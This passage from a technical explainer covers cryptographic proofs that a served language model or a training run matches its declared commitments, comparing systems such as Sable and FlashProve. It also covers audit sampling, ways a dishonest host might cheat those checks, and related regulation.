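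Sable needs such limits too. A dot product near 2^29 fits below its prime, 2^31 − 2^24 + 1 (about 2.13 × 10^9), but the rounding equation has two more terms. One is the quotient times a power of two, a product that Sable limits to 2^30, and the other is a rounding term of at most 2^23. Together the three terms stay below 1.62 × 10^9, so the expression cannot wrap around the prime to a value in the table.

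When attention adds up weighted values over many tokens, Sable works in blocks of 4,096 tokens to keep each partial sum below 2^29, and rounds each partial sum before adding them together. Solberg reports that a randomized search during development found false values that the equations accepted because one bound was missing. With a 255-bit field, these sums stay far below p, but the arithmetic is slower.

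### Opening the commitments without a live verifier

After the backward pass, many claims about the weights and other committed tables remain. The prover merges them with random coefficients and further sumchecks, then opens the commitments together. Sable opens every committed column at 153 random places, four values at a time, so proof size depends more on the number of columns than on the number of values.

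In the protocol described so far, the verifier has to send random challenges. With the Fiat-Shamir transform, the prover instead computes each challenge as a hash of all earlier messages, so anyone can check the finished proof later. The hash must also cover the statement being proved, or the prover could adjust the statement after seeing the challenges. In Sable, the hash covers the weight commitment, the prompt, the reply, and a digest of the model's constants and tables.

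Without a live verifier, a cheating prover can retry in private. If one attempt succeeds with probability at most ε, a prover that computes Q hashes succeeds with probability at most Qε. Sable's ε is 2^−103, so 2^60 hashes give a probability of at most 2^−43. This calculation treats the hash as a random function. In 2025, Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov found that a prover who may choose the computation can defeat Fiat-Shamir versions of GKR. Designers now guard against this by restricting that choice and hashing a description of the computation first. For Sable, a public registry publishes the digest and the weight commitment, and the verifier must never accept either from the server.

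### Keeping the weights secret

Sable does not hide the weights, and Solberg calculates how quickly they would leak. A column of 2^23 weights becomes 2^24 encoded values, and any half of these determines the whole column. The encoded values are divided into 2^22 groups of four, and each proof reveals 153 groups at random. After T proofs, a client has seen on average a fraction 1 − e^(−153T/2^22) of the encoded values, which reaches one half at about 19,000 proofs. The client could then recover every weight by linear algebra. Solberg therefore recommends the system only for models whose weights are already public.

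To hide the sumcheck messages, the prover can commit to a random polynomial h and state its sum H. The verifier draws ρ, and they run sumcheck on g + ρh, whose sum should be c + ρH. In the first worked example, the honest message was 7X + 3 and the sum was 13. Suppose the message for h is 20X + 41, with sum 5 modulo 97, and ρ is 2. The prover sends 47X + 85, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 23 modulo 97, matching 13 + 2·5. Because the verifier does not know h's message, the honest message could be any line whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 13 modulo 97.

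The opened values of the weights need masks as well. Masking need not add much prover time. In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, Dalal puts the increase at about 3 percent for VEIL, a tool from the company Succinct that adds zero knowledge to hash-based proofs. But a hiding commitment may only be usable a limited number of times. According to Solberg, the one in Anthropic's FlashProve serves at most 688,127 batches of requests, after which the host has to make a new one.

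### What counts as a complete reply

Even if a proof is sound, a host can mislead the client by cutting the reply short. Suppose the full reply is "The drug is safe, but not with alcohol." If the proof shows only that each token follows correctly from the previous ones, the host can send just "The drug is safe" with a valid proof. Sable's statement therefore also requires that the reply end with a stop token or reach the agreed maximum length, and that no stop token appear earlier.

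A host could also cheat when sampling is random, by trying many seeds and keeping the answer it likes best. In Sable, the seed depends on a random number from the client. The client also needs to see the full input, including any system prompt that the host adds.

FlashProve offers a weaker guarantee. According to Solberg, its default proof checks only one token, the model's top choice after a window of text. An optional mode checks every token of a reply, but against a looser standard. Neither mode checks sampling, and a reply that has been cut short still passes as a complete one.

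### From zkLLM to FlashProve

zkLLM (2024) combined sumcheck with a lookup argument for language models of up to 13 billion parameters, and Solberg puts its proving time at under 15 minutes per inference. zkGPT (2025) proved GPT-2, a much smaller model, in about 22 seconds on a CPU. Both systems use large fields. Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *DeepProve*, object that zkGPT is a partial implementation for a single token and that zkLLM covers only parts of the computation, such as softmax. Their own system, DeepProve, covers all generated tokens and runs 20 to 60 times faster than earlier work.

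Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which hides the weights. FlashProve runs sumcheck about 2,000 times per inference, according to 杨's *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统* (2026). Its test model, Llama 4 Maverick, has 400 billion parameters but uses about 17 billion for each token, and the prover's work depends on the number used.

| | DeepProve | Sable | FlashProve |
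|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2; Gemma 3 | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama 4 Maverick |
| Tokens per proof | – | 4,096 | 1,024 |
| Proving time | 174 and 86 tokens a minute | 92.5 seconds | about 110 tokens a second |
| Proof size | – | 134.8 MiB | 18.78 MB |
| Verification | 1 to 3.7 seconds | 19 seconds, one CPU core | 17 seconds, 24 CPU threads |
| Hides weights | yes | no | yes |

FlashProve's speed depends on batching. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that one H100 GPU proves a batch of 24 requests in 221 to 226 seconds. A single request runs at 17.41 tokens a second, so 1,024 tokens take about a minute. The host needs about 290 gigabytes of memory and takes 39 minutes to commit to the weights. Sable takes 398 seconds to produce a proof for 16,384 tokens on one RTX PRO 6000 GPU.

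These figures are much better than those of VerInf, an earlier open-source system that also proved outputs of Llama 4 Maverick. 智东西's *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (2026) reports that, for 1,000 tokens, VerInf took 14.3 hours to produce a 93.6-gigabyte proof and 17.7 hours to verify it. VerInf ran on a DGX Spark, a desktop machine far weaker than an H100 server, so only part of the difference in proving time comes from better methods.

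Proving still takes far more computing time than running the model. Solberg gives a factor of 41 to 50 for Sable, and Anthropic measured about 72 to 94 for FlashProve, but the baselines differ. Sable is compared with Solberg's own engine running the integer model, and FlashProve with vLLM, a widely used serving program, running an 8-bit floating-point version of Maverick on eight H100s. At FlashProve's 110 tokens a second, a factor of 72 implies that vLLM handles about 8,000 tokens a second per GPU. Under the heaviest load in the test, vLLM used each GPU more efficiently, which raised the factor to 94 although the prover was no slower. Solberg also compares the systems by time per token per active parameter. On this measure, FlashProve is about as fast as Sable on ordinary models and 6 to 11 times faster than Sable on a mixture-of-experts model, which, like Maverick, uses only some of its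 parameters for each token.

According to Solberg, FlashProve's top token differs from the 16-bit model's at 6.8 percent of positions on one set of text and 9.4 percent on another. Sable's figure is 13.7 percent, but for a different model, Qwen2.5-32B. FlashProve has no published results on task benchmarks, so it is harder to tell how much its rounding affects the answers.

FlashProve comes with machine-checked proofs, written in the proof assistant Lean, that its protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*). The proofs also show that a slow verifier written in Lean accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers. Most users would run a faster C++ verifier, which agreed with the Lean version on every test proof but has no such guarantee. Anthropic does not promise that the paper,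 the Lean protocol and the running code match exactly, so someone still has to compare them by hand.

The Lean proofs do not cover the prover's code. A bug there cannot make a sound verifier accept a false claim, but it could make proofs of true claims fail or expose the weights, for example through poorly generated masks.

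## Checking claims about deployed models and training runs

The systems described so far prove statements about single replies, but an auditor or regulator usually wants to check a broader claim about a developer. Proofs can support three such claims if the developer commits to the right things early enough.

| Claim | What the developer commits to | Deadline | What the verifier still takes on trust |
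|---|---|---|---|
| Clients get the model that evaluators tested | Weights, settings and hidden prompts | Before the evaluation | Every reply that comes without a proof |
| A benchmark score is real | Weights and scoring rule | Before the auditor picks the questions | That the questions measure the right thing |
| A training run followed a declared procedure | Data, initial weights, procedure and random seeds, then the weights after each step | Before the first step, then during the run | Where the data came from, and that no other run took place |

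For the first claim, evaluators and clients have to check replies against the same commitment. If the weights are public, anyone can recompute Sable's commitment from the published files, as Solberg notes. If the weights are secret, the evaluator needs proofs for its own test replies, because the host could otherwise give it a different model to test. The evaluator also has to test the integer model, because the proofs cover only that version. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a workshop account published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes this use as feasible with current methods and commercially valuable.

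### Proving a benchmark score

A developer can prove a model's test score by running the committed model on every question and proving together that it produced the answers and that they were scored correctly. South and colleagues proposed such certificates in 2024. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) reports that South and colleagues' largest model had about 250,000 parameters.

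Such a certificate can be valid and still mislead, because a developer that knows the questions can train the model on them first. zkLLMPoT, the auditing system of Liang and colleagues, prevents this by having the developer commit to the weights before the auditor chooses the test texts. The auditor also sets the scoring rule and the range of acceptable scores before choosing the texts. Once the texts are chosen, the developer proves the score with one forward pass.

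The score can be the model's loss, which measures how poorly it predicts a text. Comparing the loss on two groups of texts can test for fairness, and an unusually low loss on one document suggests that the developer trained on it. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment in which extra training on biomedical text lowered the loss on such text from 1.32 to 0.99, a change far larger than the proof's rounding errors.

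For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, the estimated proving time is 41 to 59 seconds for 512 tokens, with proofs of 17 to 20 MiB. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the estimate is 131 seconds. These estimates add up measurements of separate operations on synthetic data, so a complete prover may be slower. Even at this speed, a test of 1,000 questions with 512 tokens each would take 11 to 16 hours on the smaller models if the developer proved the answers one by one. The auditor should record every attempt, because a developer could commit to 20 versions of a model and publish only the best certificate.

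### Spot checks on a deployed model

A host that serves millions of replies cannot practically prove them all, but an auditor can demand proofs for a random sample. Suppose the host answers 1 percent of requests with a cheaper model. The probability that 300 randomly chosen replies include none from that model is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent, so the auditor has about a 95 percent chance of catching the host.

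The proportion of GPU time that proofs add depends on how much traffic the host has. Pogorelec gives FlashProve's overhead as 72 to 94 times that of inference, so proving one reply in 1,000 adds about 7 to 9 percent to GPU time. At that rate, the auditor has 300 proofs after 300,000 replies. For a host with 10 million replies, the same 300 proofs add less than 0.3 percent. The auditor would have to insist on FlashProve's optional mode, since the default proof covers only one token.

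Rare or targeted substitutions are harder to detect. If the host substitutes 0.1 percent of replies, checking 300 proofs catches it only 26 percent of the time, and the auditor needs about 3,000 to reach 95 percent. If the host cheats only one customer, who receives one reply in 10,000, it escapes detection in 97 percent of 300-proof audits unless the auditor samples each customer separately.

The host must fix its replies before it learns which ones the auditor will check. Otherwise it could use the advertised model for those and a cheaper one for the rest. For example, the host can hash each day's prompts and replies into a tree and publish the root, so that clients can check that their own replies are included. The auditor then draws the sample, and can show that it did not pick the sample to suit itself by committing to a random seed beforehand and revealing it afterwards. Peigné-Lefebvre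 and colleagues use the same order for training records. They point out that a published root does not guarantee that the developer still has the data behind it, so an auditor has to treat missing data as a failed check.

An honest host can also fail the check if it serves a floating-point model but proves an integer one. For example, two candidate tokens might score 4.003 and 4.001 in floating point but 4.000 and 4.002 after rounding to integers, so the integer model picks the other token. At the mismatch rates Solberg reports for FlashProve, a 1,000-token reply would contain dozens of such differences. Song (2026) adds in *FlashProve-Next* that whether a proof succeeds depends on the model's hidden values, so repeated failures leak information about them. The host can avoid both problems by serving the integer model. The auditor could instead tolerate small deviations, but this gives a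 dishonest host some room to cheat.

### Proving a training step

A proof of training covers the computation that produced the weights. The developer commits to the data, the initial weights and the procedure, including the random seed that determines the order of the data. In each training step, the forward pass computes the model's predictions for a batch and their loss. The backward pass computes gradients, which measure how the loss would change with each weight. The update moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

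Take a layer with inputs X, weights W and outputs Y = XW, and let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to Y. The backward pass needs two more matrix products: XᵀG, the gradient for the weights, and GWᵀ, which goes back to the previous layer. With simple gradient descent the new weights are

W′ = W − η·XᵀG,

where η is the learning rate. Sumcheck can prove all three products, and lookups handle rounding and nonlinear steps.

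For a single weight of 3, an input of 2 and a target of 10, the output is 6. If the loss is ½(6 − 10)², then G, the gradient of the loss with respect to the output, is −4, and the weight's gradient is 2·(−4) = −8. With a learning rate of 1/8, the new weight is 3 − (1/8)(−8) = 4. If a developer claims a new weight of 5, that value does not satisfy the update equation.

Each step's proof starts from the commitment to the weights that the previous step ended with, which links the steps in a chain from the initial weights to the final ones. The prover can also make each proof show that the previous proof was valid, so the verifier only has to check the last one.

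Sun and Zhang's zkDL (2023) put the training of a convolutional network into a single circuit and handled models with tens of millions of parameters, according to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues. In 2024, Kaizen, by Abbaszadeh and colleagues, proved full training steps for VGG-11, an image-recognition network, and ZKAudit did the same for the smaller MobileNet v2. VeriLoRA (2026) proves a step of LoRA fine-tuning, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

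| System | Model | Parameters | What it proves | Proving time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | VGG-11 | 10.1 million | One training step | 882 s | 1.63 MB |
| ZKAudit | MobileNet v2 | 3.5 million | One training step | 328 s | 9.03 kB |
| VeriLoRA | OPT-13B | 13 billion | One fine-tuning step | about 250 s | – |
| zkLLMPoT | OPT-1.3B | 1.3 billion | One evaluation | 58.8 s | 17.0 MiB |

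zkLLMPoT's full title calls it a proof of training, but it omits the backward pass and the update. Its speed therefore says little about how fast anyone could prove training itself.

Frontier training runs are far larger than anything Kaizen handled. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100 GPUs. Kaizen's network was about 40,000 times smaller, and proving each training step took 882 seconds. At that rate, a run of 100,000 steps would take 2.8 years to prove.

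### A proposal for frontier training

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that an auditor can verify frontier training by sampling the computation. They cite an earlier estimate that full proofs would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000, which would turn a $100 million run into a $50 trillion one. Their proposal works as follows:

1. The developer commits to the data, the initial weights and a private description of one training step.
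2. During training, it publishes hashes of six tables of intermediate values per layer at every step.
3. A device that the auditor trusts hashes the traffic between machines, which stops the developer from inventing records of a run that never happened.
4. Once the records are final, the auditor picks steps and table entries at random. The developer reruns those steps and proves that the chosen entries are correct.

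The proposal has the developer use a zkVM, a system for proving that a program ran correctly, to recompute the sampled entries with the GPU's own rounding rules. It does not use sumcheck, which, like Freivalds' check, fails on floating-point arithmetic. If 1 percent of a table's entries are wrong, the probability that 4,605 random samples all miss them is about 10^−20, but it rises to 63 percent if only 0.01 percent are wrong.

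Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that verification would add $2 million to $10 million to the cost of a $100 million training run the size of Llama 3.1 405B. Most of this comes from forcing GPUs to produce identical results every time, which slowed training by 1.6 to 8.2 percent in their measurements on a 7-billion-parameter model. Proving one full step would take about seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost about $14,000. They suggest 10,000 checks of single operations, 500 of single layers, 100 of six-layer chains and 10 of full steps, for about $326,000 in total. The proving costs are estimates, and they expect a deployable proof of concept to take about three years.

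These checks are better at finding widespread cheating than at finding a single altered step. If the 10,610 checks fall on random steps in a run of 100,000, they miss any particular step about nine times in ten.

A regulator that only wants to know whether a run stayed below a compute limit needs far fewer checks, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate would cost $15,000 to $25,000. If the developer trains on twice as much data as it declared, half of the steps use undeclared data, so seven random checks find at least one such step with a probability of 1 − 2^−7, or about 99 percent.

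Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider the proof of the backward pass the riskiest part of their plan, and a fundamental obstacle there would force them to redesign the protocol. They write that nobody has demonstrated such a proof for a model with at least a million parameters, which holds only for native floating point. Kaizen demonstrated one for a model with 10.1 million parameters in fixed-point arithmetic.

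Exact replay is also a demanding assumption because every library, compiler and custom GPU program has to behave identically each time, and a software update can break this unnoticed. When the GPUs in one machine split a layer, the available ways of fixing the order of addition cut communication bandwidth by 64 to 89 percent. The proposal also covers only the pre-training of dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning, both increasingly important for frontier AI, would need extensions that do not exist yet.

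### Other runs, data sources and safety

A proof about one run does not rule out other runs. The network device can reveal undeclared training steps in a monitored data centre, but it cannot detect an undeclared data centre. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that developers could use unmonitored compute to get around almost any limit on AI research. He proposes that companies regularly report how they divide their compute among AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors verify the reports. Proofs of particular workloads could support these reports, but auditors would still need to know how much hardware a company has.

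A commitment also doesn't show where data came from, since a developer can commit to stolen data as easily as to licensed data. As a partial remedy, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have the developer run a public classifier on randomly chosen records inside the proof and show that it flags less than an agreed share of them. This keeps the records private, but the result is only as reliable as the classifier. To establish the data's origin, an auditor would need outside evidence, such as a supplier's signature on the data.

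A model can also be dangerous even if the developer trained and served it exactly as declared. A regulator can require a proven score on a safety test, but the score covers only that test. Liang and colleagues warn against reading their certificate as a broader guarantee of a model's safety, provenance or fitness for a particular use.

### Cheaper ways to check a host

Full proofs are the most expensive way to check inference, and several alternatives cost less if the verifier can accept their conditions.

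| Method | What it requires | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted hardware | Special chips and trust in their maker | Approved software ran, if the chip's keys and firmware are secure |
| Re-execution | A verifier with the weights, full prompt and random seed | The reply matches the declared model, exactly or within a tolerance |
| Activation fingerprints | A verifier with the weights and full prompt | Detection of the changes covered by tests, with no mathematical bound |
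| Proofs of sampled computation | A committed record of the computation | Large deviations almost never pass |
| Full proofs | An integer model and 41 to 94 times the computing time | The output is exactly what the committed model produces, with negligible error |

noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* describes a trusted-hardware scheme that Anthropic published in 2025 with Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular. A chip measures the software at every stage of start-up, and a server releases decryption keys only if the measurements match the expected values. Irregular presents the approach as a way to protect model weights and users' data. To use it as evidence about a reply, a client would have to trust the chip maker's keys and firmware, which is Song's main objection.

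Re-execution takes much less compute than generating a proof. Rerunning one reply in 1,000 adds about 0.1 percent to GPU time. But the auditor needs the weights, and for a closed model this probably means working inside the developer's data centre.

Fingerprints of a model's internal values reduce the need for exact replay. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) records these fingerprints as compact hashes while the model generates text. Another provider with the same model can check the hashes with a fraction of the original computation, despite small rounding differences between GPUs. In experiments, *TOPLOC* detected every change to the model, prompt or precision, with no false alarms. These results do not rule out that a host could design a substitution to match the hashes.

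Sampling can also reduce the computation needed for a proof. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the prover commits to a record of the whole computation and opens only randomly chosen paths through it. On Llama-2-7B and a small image network, this cut proving times from minutes to milliseconds.

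FlashProve-Next combines sampling with zero-knowledge proofs for models served in their native floating-point arithmetic. Despite its name, it comes from an independent researcher. The host records the inputs and outputs of each block of computation, and the proof checks a random selection of blocks. Each check starts from the block's recorded inputs and allows only for that block's rounding error, so rounding errors do not build up across layers. In calibration tests on five models, the checks rejected none of 1.85 million honestly computed matrix blocks.

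Under the default settings, however, a host can skip just under half of the computation in every reply, or replace just under half of the generated tokens, and always pass. Song chose this threshold because common ways of cheating, such as switching to a smaller model, affect most or all of the computation. If at least half is wrong, 105 random samples all miss it with a probability of at most 2^−105, and even a host that makes 2^64 attempts succeeds with a probability of at most 2^−41. Lowering the threshold to 10 percent requires 691 samples and about 6.6 times as much proving work.

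Song also excludes an attack in which the host sets the internal values for most of the prompt to zero in the upper layers. Each later block is then consistent with its inputs, and in one example the host avoids about 70 percent of the work of processing the prompt. Song considers the attack exotic because its only purpose would be to fool this proof system. An auditor facing a determined adversary has less reason to ignore it.

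### Pacing rules and current law

Anthropic writes that proofs of inference could help verify compliance with AI pacing requirements (rules that delay the development of more capable AI). Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, explains that if countries agreed to pause training, operators of monitored data centres could use these proofs to show that they were only running permitted models. Lui warns against relying on this approach alone. Verifying training is harder, but it would allow some training to continue within agreed limits.

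*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* gives examples of rules that the United States, China and other countries might adopt. One would require developers to commit all checkpoints and their training data to an independent body without revealing them. This rule would create the records needed for later proofs.

No law appears to require cryptographic proofs of inference or training yet. The EU AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 operations for models with systemic risk, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that enforcement relies on developers' own reports. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), California's SB 53 lets companies design their own risk management but requires them to disclose evidence about it, and government bodies can verify their claims. The law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. *AI Regulation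 Push Demands Verified Development Pacing* (Mills, 2026) reports that AI policy leaders from these three states have called for shared development timelines with independent verification. To accept cryptographic proofs as verification, a regulator would have to specify who holds the commitments, which version of a model they cover and how auditors draw their samples.
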